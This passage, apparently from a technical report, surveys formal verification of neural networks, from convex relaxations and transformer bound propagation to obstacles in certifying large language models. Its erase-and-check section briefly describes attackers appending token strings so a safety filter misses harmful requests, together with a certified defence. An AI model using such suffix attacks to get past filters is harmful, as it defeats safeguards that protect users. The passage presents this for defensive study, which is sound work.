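Tighter relaxations might avoid these problems. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which functions can be computed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation analyzes exactly. An analysis is exact if its lower and upper bounds equal the function's minimum and maximum on every input box. They considered continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute.

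The first three columns of the table cover functions of one input. The analysis of DeepPoly uses the same lower slope, 0 or 1, for every unstable ReLU.

| Relaxation | Only rising or only falling | Convex | All | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepPoly, fixed slope | Yes | Yes | Left open | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

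One can build a rising function by adding up clipped ramps. Each ramp is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding the ramps' ranges gives the exact range of their sum.

Boxes can't give exact ranges for convex functions in general, because these functions can fall and then rise. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, boxes give the range [0, 2]. The triangle relaxation gives the correct range, [0, 1], because the upper lines of the two triangles, ½x + ½ and −½x + ½, add up to 1.

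The triangle relaxation also gives the correct range for −x + 2·ReLU(x), another network for |x|. DeepPoly with slope 0 does not, because its lower bound is −x, which falls to −1. Each bend in a convex function can come from a ReLU that is active to the left or right of it, so the number of combinations doubles with each bend. The triangle relaxation gives the correct range for all of them, while DeepPoly with slope 0 does so for only one.

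With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a function as simple as max(x, y). The obvious network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line bounds the output by ½x + ½y + ½, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network avoids the problem. They choose a region around a point where x = y, small enough that every ReLU either keeps its state there or switches exactly on the line x = y. Within that region, they can replace the network with a single ReLU plus a linear term without loosening the triangle bounds. The replacement must still compute the maximum, so it can only be y + ReLU(x − y).

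This is surprising because the range of max(x, y) is easy to find. The function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of the box is enough. But the theorem doesn't imply a large error. On a square with sides of length s, the bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by s/2, so the error shrinks as the square gets smaller.

### Relaxing whole layers together

Joint constraints on several neurons can solve the last example. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) asked whether enough such constraints would make a verifier complete. They studied an idealized relaxation that works layer by layer, enclosing all the input-output combinations of a whole layer in the smallest convex shape. kPoly and PRIMA are looser versions of it.

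Even this relaxation is incomplete. Their smallest counterexample has one input x between −1 and 1. With the output scaled for simplicity, it is

p = ReLU(x + 1), q = ReLU(x), z = 2|p − 1| + 2|q − ½|,

where a second layer of ReLUs computes the absolute values. As x increases, the pair (p, q) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). On this path, z is never below 1. But any convex shape that contains (0, 0) and (2, 1) also contains their midpoint, (1, ½), where z = 0. The second layer's relaxation has to cover every point of the shape it receives, so the lower bound on z is at most 0.

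Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large, but its size alone means little because the true outputs grow too. Mao and colleagues also proved that the computed range can be any number of times wider than the true range.

Relaxing blocks of several consecutive layers together doesn't close the gap in general. Even if each block covers 99% of the network's depth, one can insert enough layers that copy their inputs between the two halves of the counterexample to keep any block from containing both. Only a block that spans the whole network is always exact. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh. They also checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

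They give two ways to restore completeness. One is to change the network. Let m and n be the exact minimum and maximum of its output y over the input region. Appending

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

leaves every real output unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs is always between 0 and n − m. This is a linear constraint, so the layer's convex shape satisfies it too, and the final bounds are exactly m and n. The construction requires the very numbers that the verifier is supposed to find, so it proves that a suitable network exists but isn't a practical algorithm.

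Mao and colleagues contrast this with the impossibility result for max(x, y), but the clipping works for one fixed input region, while the impossibility result requires exact bounds on every box. For a fixed region, clipping can make even box bounds exact. For example, if x and y lie between 0 and 1, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) computes their maximum, and its box bounds are exactly [0, 1].

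The function max(x, y) does separate the two kinds of relaxation, though. In y + ReLU(x − y), relating the ReLU's output to both y and x − y gives the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the sum is at most 1. The same argument gives exact bounds on any other box. kPoly would not find this constraint because it relates unstable ReLUs only to their own inputs, and there is only one unstable ReLU here.

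The other way is to split the input region until each part keeps a convex shape through all the layers. In the counterexample, one split at x = 0 is enough, because (p, q) then moves along a straight line in each part. If a verifier with single-neuron relaxations splits until every ReLU is stable, it must also split at x = ½.

This difference can grow exponentially. For the maximum of d inputs, computed by comparing them one after another, the idealized relaxation gets exact bounds without splitting, while DeepPoly needs 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. In practice, a verifier doesn't need exact bounds to prove a property, and computing the ideal convex shapes takes far too long for large networks.

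### What the theorems imply for trained networks

The positive and negative results are consistent because they fix different things in advance. In the universal approximation theorem, one first chooses the function and the error and then looks for a network. The universal convex barrier concerns a given network, which may be a bad choice for its function. The counterexample's output z, for instance, also equals

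1 + 2·ReLU(−x) + 4·ReLU(x − ½).

On this network, the triangle relaxation gives the exact range, [1, 3], and even boxes give the correct lower bound.

Benchmarks also fix ε in advance and require only the correct class, not an exact range. Suppose the sign of a continuous function determines which of two classes an image belongs to, and the function stays above 2δ throughout an image's perturbation region. By the universal approximation theorem, there is a network for which boxes give a lower bound above δ, which proves the class. The same network works for all such images and, with the signs reversed, for those of the other class. At a fixed ε, certified accuracy with boxes can therefore match any accuracy that a continuous function achieves robustly with some margin, provided the network can be arbitrarily large.

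Mirman and colleagues presented their three-point theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The theorem can explain at most part of that gap, because it requires a single network to work at every radius up to the midpoint between the classes. The theorems do not determine how large a certifiable network for CIFAR-10 would have to be, or whether gradient descent could find it.

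Because of this barrier, a complete verification method needs something besides a convex relaxation, such as case splits. For training, Mao and colleagues suggest multi-neuron relaxations, because more functions can be represented by networks on which these relaxations are exact, but they did not test this. Box relaxations are the least expressive of those discussed here, yet training with them has usually produced the best networks, so greater expressivity alone may not help.

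## Can these bounds be carried through a transformer?

Researchers have carried bounds through transformers, but so far only through small ones, often with simplified layers. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and the earlier verifiers' rules for ReLU don't cover such products.

### What attention adds

A transformer for text first turns each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A sentence of n words becomes a matrix X with n rows. Each layer multiplies X by three fixed weight matrices to get the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, and then computes

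attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is a fixed number. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score for a pair of words, the sum of the products of one word's query entries and the other's key entries. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then replaces each word's vector with a weighted average over the whole sentence. The layer adds its input back in, normalises the result and passes it through a small ReLU network.

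Computing Q, K and V is an affine step, which DeepPoly and zonotopes handle exactly. The other two multiplications are harder because a perturbation can change both factors. For a sentence of 20 words and vectors of 512 numbers, computing the scores in one layer takes 20 × 20 × 512 = 204,800 such products, and computing the weighted averages takes the same number.

The difficulty grows after the first layer. If an attacker changes only one word, both factors are uncertain in just one of the first layer's 400 scores, the one that compares the changed word with itself. But attention mixes the changed word into every other word's vector, so from the second layer on, both factors are uncertain in all 400 scores.

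### Bounding a product

Suppose the perturbation moves a single number e between −1 and 1, and that a query entry and a key entry are

q = 2 + e, k = 2 − e.

The product of q and k is 4 − e², which is always between 3 and 4. A box analysis uses only the ranges of q and k, which are both [1, 3], so it bounds the product by [1, 9]. To reach 9, q and k would both have to be 3, which would require e to be 1 and −1 at once.

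In 2020, Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues published linear bounds for the operations in a transformer, in the style of CROWN. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call this work foundational and still use it as their baseline. Its rule for products follows from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative. If q lies in [q_L, q_U] and k in [k_L, k_U], then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) ≥ 0 and (q − q_L)(k − k_L) ≥ 0. Expanding these gives

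qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U,
qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L.

Both right-hand sides are linear in q and k, so a verifier can substitute backwards through them as DeepPoly does. In the example, the upper bound is 3q + k − 3 = 5 + 2e, which is at most 7. The lower bound is q + k − 1, which equals 3 because e cancels. The computed range is therefore [3, 7], which is half as wide as the range from the box analysis but four times as wide as the true range.

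### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax gives word i the weight

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores in a row. Suppose there are two words whose scores are always equal, and both can be anything from −1 to 1. Each weight is then always ½. But bounding the numerator and the denominator separately allows weights from 0.07 to 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing by the numerator first helps:

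w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

Even with separate intervals for the two scores, this gives [0.12, 0.88]. A method that tracks how the scores are related computes s₂ − s₁ = 0 and gets exactly ½.

The weights also depend on each other because they add up to 1. If both words have a value entry of 10, their weighted average must be 10. With separate intervals of [0.12, 0.88] for the weights, the bounds on the average are 2.4 and 17.6. Adding the constraint w₁ + w₂ = 1 restores the exact result.

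Another approach is to change the network. Liao and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax. According to Liu and colleagues, this turns verification into a mixed-integer problem with quadratic constraints, which a solver can handle exactly but which scales less well.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a word's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average is linear, but the divisor depends on the input and can be close to zero. If the vector has two entries, x₁ and x₂, the normalised first entry is 1 when x₁ is larger and −1 when x₂ is larger, so a tiny change in the input can flip it. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which makes this jump steep but continuous.

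Verification researchers often leave this division out. The standard transformers that Liu and colleagues trained for their tests normalise without computing the variance. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP use batch normalisation, which is affine after training because it divides by fixed numbers.

### DeepT brings zonotopes to attention

The SRI Lab's verifier for transformers is DeepT, which Gregory Bonaert, Dimitar Dimitrov, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev presented in 2021. It introduced an abstract domain called the multi-norm zonotope.

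In an ordinary zonotope, every noise term ranges from −1 to 1 independently of the others, which suits an ℓ∞ ball. Perturbations of word embeddings are often limited in ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance instead. A multi-norm zonotope can also contain noise terms that share a limit. The range of 3e₁ + 4e₂ shows the difference:

- If e₁ and e₂ are independent, it is [−7, 7].
- If e₁² + e₂² ≤ 1, as in an ℓ2 ball, it is [−5, 5].
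- If |e₁| + |e₂| ≤ 1, as in an ℓ1 ball, it is [−4, 4].

For an embedding with 512 entries and equal coefficients, enclosing an ℓ1 ball in a box would make the range 512 times too wide.

Zonotopes suit attention because the product of two zonotope formulas is easy to expand. If q = α₀ + Σαᵢeᵢ and k = β₀ + Σβⱼeⱼ, then

qk = α₀β₀ + Σ(α₀βᵢ + β₀αᵢ)eᵢ + ΣΣαᵢβⱼeᵢeⱼ.

The first two parts already form a zonotope formula, so only the double sum needs an approximation. In the example with q = 2 + e and k = 2 − e, the product is 4 − e². A quick bound uses only the sizes of the coefficients, so it treats −e² as anything from −1 to 1 and gives [3, 5]. A more careful bound uses the fact that a square is never negative, and encloses the product in 3.5 + ½e_new, which has the exact range [3, 4]. The careful bound takes much longer to compute than the quick one, because with m noise terms it has to check all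 m² entries of the double sum.

The number of noise terms is also a problem, because every approximated product can add one. With 20 words and eight attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run side by side, a single layer has 3,200 scores. A verifier can limit the growth by merging small terms. For instance, it can replace

3 + 2e₁ + 0.1e₂ − 0.05e₃ with 3 + 2e₁ + 0.15e_new.

The range stays the same, but the formula no longer shares e₂ and e₃ with other neurons, so those parts can't cancel later. Since each neuron gets its own new term, merging reduces the total number of terms only if it removes more terms than there are neurons.

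### Choosing between two planes

Shi and colleagues' upper bound on a product is a plane that touches the true surface along two edges of the box. A second plane touches it along the other two:

U₁ = k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U, U₂ = k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

In the example, U₁ is 5 + 2e and U₂ is 5 − 2e, so each alone gives an upper bound of 7. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would lower the bound to 5, but the minimum of two planes isn't linear. Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of bounds grow exponentially.

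Liu and colleagues rewrite the minimum with a ReLU, in a method they call BuFFeT:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

They then replace the ReLU with a lower line of slope α, as in DeepPoly, which gives the bound

(1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂, with α between 0 and 1.

Shi and colleagues' rule is the case α = 0. In the example, setting α = ½ cancels e and gives an upper bound of 5. The lower bounds on a product work the same way, with a maximum instead of a minimum.

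BuFFeT has two versions. r-BuFFeT sets α to 0 or 1 with DeepPoly's area rule. o-BuFFeT optimises all the slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does, and stops once the bound proves the property.

The description of r-BuFFeT has a gap. The area rule compares the upper and lower bounds of the ReLU's input, which the published formula computes from the separate intervals of q and k. The two bounds then always have the same size, (q_U − q_L)(k_U − k_L), so the rule doesn't favour either plane. Tracing the input back through earlier layers can give unequal bounds. Since r-BuFFeT's results differ from the baseline's, the program presumably does this or breaks ties in favour of the second plane.

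The tests used ten classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, each with eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. Two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers and 12 heads. Half of the classifiers were trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with accuracies of about 81% to 83%, and half on Yelp reviews, with accuracies of about 91%. On 140 tasks per classifier, Liu and colleagues searched for the largest ε they could certify, where ε is the maximum ℓ1 distance that one word's embedding can move.

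With a single layer, the three methods certified similar radii, which makes sense because few products there have two uncertain factors when only one word changes. With six layers, r-BuFFeT's radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's and o-BuFFeT's up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times.

The table shows the average time per task on SST, using two GPUs:

| Classifier | Baseline (Shi and colleagues) | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
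|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

r-BuFFeT was sometimes less precise than the baseline, and o-BuFFeT was less precise on one task. o-BuFFeT can do worse even though α = 0 is among its options, because it starts from random slopes. In one run it needed about 100 steps to prove the property and about 600 to overtake the baseline's bound. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's slopes in future.

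### What a certificate for a sentence covers

A certificate of this kind guarantees that the predicted sentiment stays the same for every point in a small ball around one word's embedding. It covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies in the ball. Most points in the ball don't correspond to any word, and Liu and colleagues concede that the ball may contain few meaningful replacements.

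A verifier can instead start from a list of synonyms and enclose their embeddings in a shape. If each of ten words has five options, there are almost 9.8 million possible sentences, and a single analysis can cover all of them. The shape still contains points that are not word embeddings, so a proof can fail even if the classifier is right on every sentence.

VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this type, safeNLP, with two safety-related tasks. One classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. The benchmark's creators rewrote each sentence in several ways, by changing characters or words or by having a language model paraphrase it. They turned all the versions into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a transformer, and enclosed these vectors in a 30-dimensional box. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer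 for every point in the box.

In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The verified network does not include Sentence-BERT, so a proof does not cover a new paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box.

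### Vision transformers in the competition

Since 2023, VNN-COMP has included a benchmark of vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat the patches like words. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which has two networks for CIFAR-10 with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The seven-layer convolutional network common in certified training is much larger, with about 17 million.

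One network has two layers and uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so each image has only four patches. The other has three layers and splits each image into 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, and their clean accuracies are 59.8% and 62.2%, respectively. The developers trained both mainly on adversarial examples and added a small IBP loss for the second.

Each property is a network's robustness on one image at ε = 1/255. There are 100 images per network, and verifiers get 100 seconds per image. The team left out images that a strong attack had broken or that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63, and n2v, a new tool from Vanderbilt University, 20.

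ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. This result needs independent confirmation, since Marabou's reported proofs of the whole benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, and it proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 residual networks, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN can apply branch and bound to operations other than ReLU. No split makes a product linear, but splitting the range of one factor tightens the planes. In the example with q = 2 + e and k = 2 − e, consider the case q ≤ 2. Then e is at most 0, so k is between 2 and 3, and the plane U₂ becomes 2q + 2k − 4, which is exactly 4. In the case q ≥ 2, the plane U₁ gives the same value. One split therefore lowers the upper bound from 7 to 4, the true maximum.

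### Splitting the work across GPUs

Larger networks also need more memory, and standard verifiers keep everything on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques for training large models to work with α,β-CROWN and tests them on two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds between the GPUs. The largest test network had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or about 1.07 billion weights. Peak memory fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. This network was wide but shallow, and the method loses precision with depth because it uses box bounds for neurons inside the divided parts. On small MNIST networks with one divided pair of layers, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost perfectly. With two pairs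 they were off by up to 5.6, and with three by up to 792, which makes them practically useless.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix before computing that layer and delete it afterwards. The calculation doesn't change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. On fully connected networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%.

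Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran this method on the competition's vision transformer with fewer layers. They first had to fix three operations in α,β-CROWN's library that were set up for one case at a time and failed when branch and bound processed several together. The bounds then matched the single-GPU results exactly.

However, sharding the weights saves almost no memory on this transformer. Its weights take up 0.3 megabytes, while verification used 1,020 megabytes on each GPU. In branch and bound, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes α, which the verifier stores separately for every neuron, property and case. On an MNIST network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide these slopes between GPUs.

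## What would it take to certify a large language model?

A certificate for a language model would prove that the model's answer to every prompt in a given set meets a stated requirement. Nobody has such a proof for a large model and a broad set of prompts. The main obstacles are the size and depth of the models, the number of possible prompts, the way models generate text, and the lack of exact definitions for words like "harmful" and "true".

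### Size and depth

Splitting the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds across several GPUs can ease the memory problem, as in the tests by Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

Verification researchers already work with networks as large as an early language model. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million. However, some of the properties to be verified in that benchmark allow only a single pixel to change.

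Depth is harder to deal with. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the width of box bounds can grow as ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Suppose a network has no ReLUs and every layer applies the first step of the two-neuron example, which maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Two layers give (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true ranges double every two layers, but the boxes double in width at every layer because ρ = 2. After 24 layers, the boxes are 4,096 times as wide as the true ranges.

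Linear bounds are exact in this example, but in a transformer they lose precision at the products, the softmax and the activation functions. Splitting into cases can recover the precision, but each further level can double the number of cases. A computer a thousand times faster would then allow only about ten more levels.

Certified training can tighten the bounds, but it reduces the accuracy of even small image classifiers. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, expect a similar loss from training that limits how fast a transformer's output can change. They argue that such training would spread attention too evenly for the model to pick out individual tokens.

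### The number of prompts

A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens and about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ that fill its context window of 1,024 tokens. No realistic amount of computing could try them all, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt in the set it is certifying.

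A verifier that analyses the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but most points between two sentences' embeddings do not correspond to any sentence. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They developed the method behind safeNLP, the VNN-COMP benchmark of reworded sentences, whose networks have only 4,226 parameters each.

Casadio and colleagues found a trade-off between proving a property and covering real sentences. ERAN proved up to 99.6% of the properties for boxes that extend 0.005 in each direction around a medical query, but boxes that small contain few other sentences. It proved at most 8.7% when the boxes were ten times as wide.

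Fitting the boxes to actual rewordings worked better. On one network for medical queries, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of these properties, Marabou 82.2% and ERAN 57.4%. For the task of recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, training on the worst points inside such boxes instead of just adding rewordings to the training data raised the share Marabou proved from 15.5% to 45.9% on one set of properties.

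A box can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. When Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to reword a question about whether the user was talking to a human, it produced a question about enjoying conversation. If that sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees the wrong answer for it. The benchmark's creators suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems, though the larger systems would remain unverified.

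Prompts also vary in length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, cite proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. A model with a fixed context window and finite precision has finitely many possible prompts, so its properties are decidable in principle, but there are far too many prompts to check them all.

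Jiang and colleagues avoid a length limit by verifying programs in C-RASP, a small language that captures many tasks transformers can learn. One such program recognises balanced brackets. It counts opening and closing brackets, and rejects the text if the closing ones ever outnumber the opening ones or the final totals differ. They translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, so that existing tools can try to prove properties for texts of every length. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. But Jiang and colleagues learn the programs from examples instead of extracting them from a trained transformer, so the proofs do not cover any transformer.

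### Generating text

An image classifier runs once per image, while a language model generates one token, adds it to the text and runs again. If a verifier cannot rule out either of two tokens at each step, it has to consider about 10³⁰ possible answers after 100 steps. Many systems also sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe answer on another.

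*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt breaks a given rule. Running the model gives the probability of every possible next token, so the verifier does not have to relax the network. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and something else with 0.1. If every answer that starts with A obeys the rule and every answer that starts with B breaks it, the probability of a violation is between 0.2 and 0.3. The verifier narrows this range by extending the undecided beginnings, most probable first.

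The verifier resolves every sequence whose probability exceeds a tolerance ε, and the paper proves that no other verifier can do this with fewer runs of the model. The number of runs is manageable because beginnings of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. With ε = 0.001, fewer than 1,000 beginnings of any given length can exceed the tolerance, so 50-token answers need at most about 50,000 runs.

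The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by far the largest models discussed here with a deterministic guarantee of this kind. But each guarantee covers only one prompt, and long answers are a problem. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 100-token answer has a probability of only about 0.00003. More computing allows a smaller ε, but the probability of a typical answer shrinks exponentially with its length.

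### No formal definition of "harmful"

For an image, the requirement is only that the predicted class stays the same. A proof that a language model's answer is true would need a formal description of the facts it refers to. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking. For example, a nurse may need to know a drug's lethal dose, but the same information could help someone plan a poisoning.

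Some requirements are easier to define than others. The *BEAVER* tests concern privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. A program can check whether an answer contains a particular e-mail address, but no simple rule identifies all toxic language. Developers could use a second neural network as a judge and require its score to stay below a threshold. The proof would then be about the judge's score, which can be wrong, and more computing power would not solve that problem.

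### Certifying a filter or a vote

Some methods certify a procedure around the model. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It protects a safety filter against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the filter no longer recognises it. For added endings of up to 20 tokens, the method works as follows:

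1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, repeating this until 20 tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

One of the versions is the original request without the attacker's ending. If the filter flags that request, the procedure rejects it with every possible ending, and proving this doesn't require analysing the filter's weights. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method provably caught more than 90% of the harmful requests in the test set.

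The guarantee does not cover rewording, or requests that the filter would miss even without an attack. Harmless prompts are also more likely to be rejected, since the filter has 21 chances to make a mistake. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions becomes far larger, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to erase 20 tokens from a prompt of 100.

Smoothing, which certifies image classifiers by a vote over noisy copies, also works for text classifiers. Suppose a filter with two possible answers sees many copies of a 20-word prompt, each with five randomly chosen words visible. If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement is visible in a quarter of the copies, so an answer that wins more than 75% of the vote will still win. With two replaced words, it needs more than about 95%. As with images, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Smoothing is less suitable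 for free text, because two answers with the same meaning may have no words in common.

### Statistical certificates

Gagandeep Singh, DeepPoly's main author, now leads a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In 2024, Isha Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues published statistical certificates for language models. To produce a certificate, they define a probability distribution over prompts, draw a random sample, check the model's answers and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a correct or unbiased answer. In one application, the prompts are questions about chains of linked facts, and they vary in wording and in how much distracting information they contain.

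If a model correctly answers all 250 prompts in a sample, we can say with 95% confidence that it has at least a 98.5% probability of correctly answering a random prompt. This method works for models of any size, including those available only through a company's interface.

The certificate still allows up to 1.5% of the answers to be wrong, and it applies only to prompts from the chosen distribution. An attacker looks for prompts that produce those wrong answers or fall outside the distribution. Testing more prompts can lower the error bound, but only in proportion to the number tested. To show with the same confidence that errors occur less than once in a million prompts, a tester would need about 3.7 million correct answers in a row.

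### Proofs about small transformers and their parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten their proofs of lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list.

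There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a brute-force proof runs the model on all of them. A shorter proof can rely on the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then has to bound how far the weights deviate from this explanation, and the many small deviations add up. Shorter proofs therefore tended to give weaker bounds, although a better explanation could improve them. Each bound covers all the lists and needs no perturbation region, but the task and models are tiny.

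Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed larger models in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They mainly asked whether an attention head still gives the most weight to the same token when every number in the input embeddings changes by up to ε. Their abstract domain, the constrained polynomial zonotope, can store products exactly, so it would keep 4 − e² in the previous section's example with q = 2 + e and k = 2 − e. It also includes the constraint that the attention weights add up to 1.

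The table shows how often they certified each property and how often it survived their attacks. The GPT-2 inputs were only eight tokens long.

| Model | Property | ε | Certified | Survived attacks | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Same predicted sentiment | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million | Same top token in layer 1 attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
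| GPT-2 small, 124 million | Same top token in layer 2 attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | Same top token in layer 2 attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million | Same next token, out of 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 18 s |

When Zhang and colleagues included the whole vocabulary in the last test, the certified share fell from 90% to 40%. Certification is even harder when a model generates several tokens. If each token had an independent 40% chance of being certified, the chance of certifying ten in a row would be about 0.01%.

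Only the layer 1 result is strictly a proof. For the other rows, the method replaces earlier layers with a linear approximation and an error term. Although a proven limit on this error exists, Zhang and colleagues estimated the error from samples and multiplied the estimate by 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sample can miss the worst case.

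The regions are also very small. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest input with a different token. The region therefore contains no real prompt except the original, which can be checked by running the model once.

The certificates can still help researchers test explanations. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one prompt.

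Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a weight on each transition, which existing tools can analyse. The conversion uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the transformer's output on the combined text. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states reproduces the transformer's outputs exactly on texts up to a chosen length. Otherwise, the automaton approximates them with a bounded error.

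Even if beginnings and endings were limited to two tokens, a table for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table grows exponentially and have not tried the method on a real transformer.

They also describe a test of whether a model's output distribution is within a distance ε of a known automaton's. They claim in a theorem that the test can separate distances just below ε from those just above it, but no test can do this with a finite sample. The existing test they build on separates ε/3 from ε.

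### Guarantees that bypass the network

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an output. Before the model generates each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result and sets the probability of the others to zero. If a medical system requires a dose between 0 and 50 milligrams, the model cannot return a dose of 500. This works for a model of any size because the proof concerns only the program that removes the tokens. But 40 milligrams may still be the wrong dose for the patient, and a length limit can leave the answer incomplete.

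A proof checker can guarantee more. The model writes a program and a formal proof that the program meets a specification, and a small, trusted checker such as Lean's accepts or rejects the proof. The model can make any number of mistakes, since the checker rejects invalid proofs. More compute helps because it allows more attempts.

The specification still has to be right. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People can write such requirements for mathematics and many programs, but not for most questions that users ask a chatbot.

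### Can formal guarantees scale to advanced AI?

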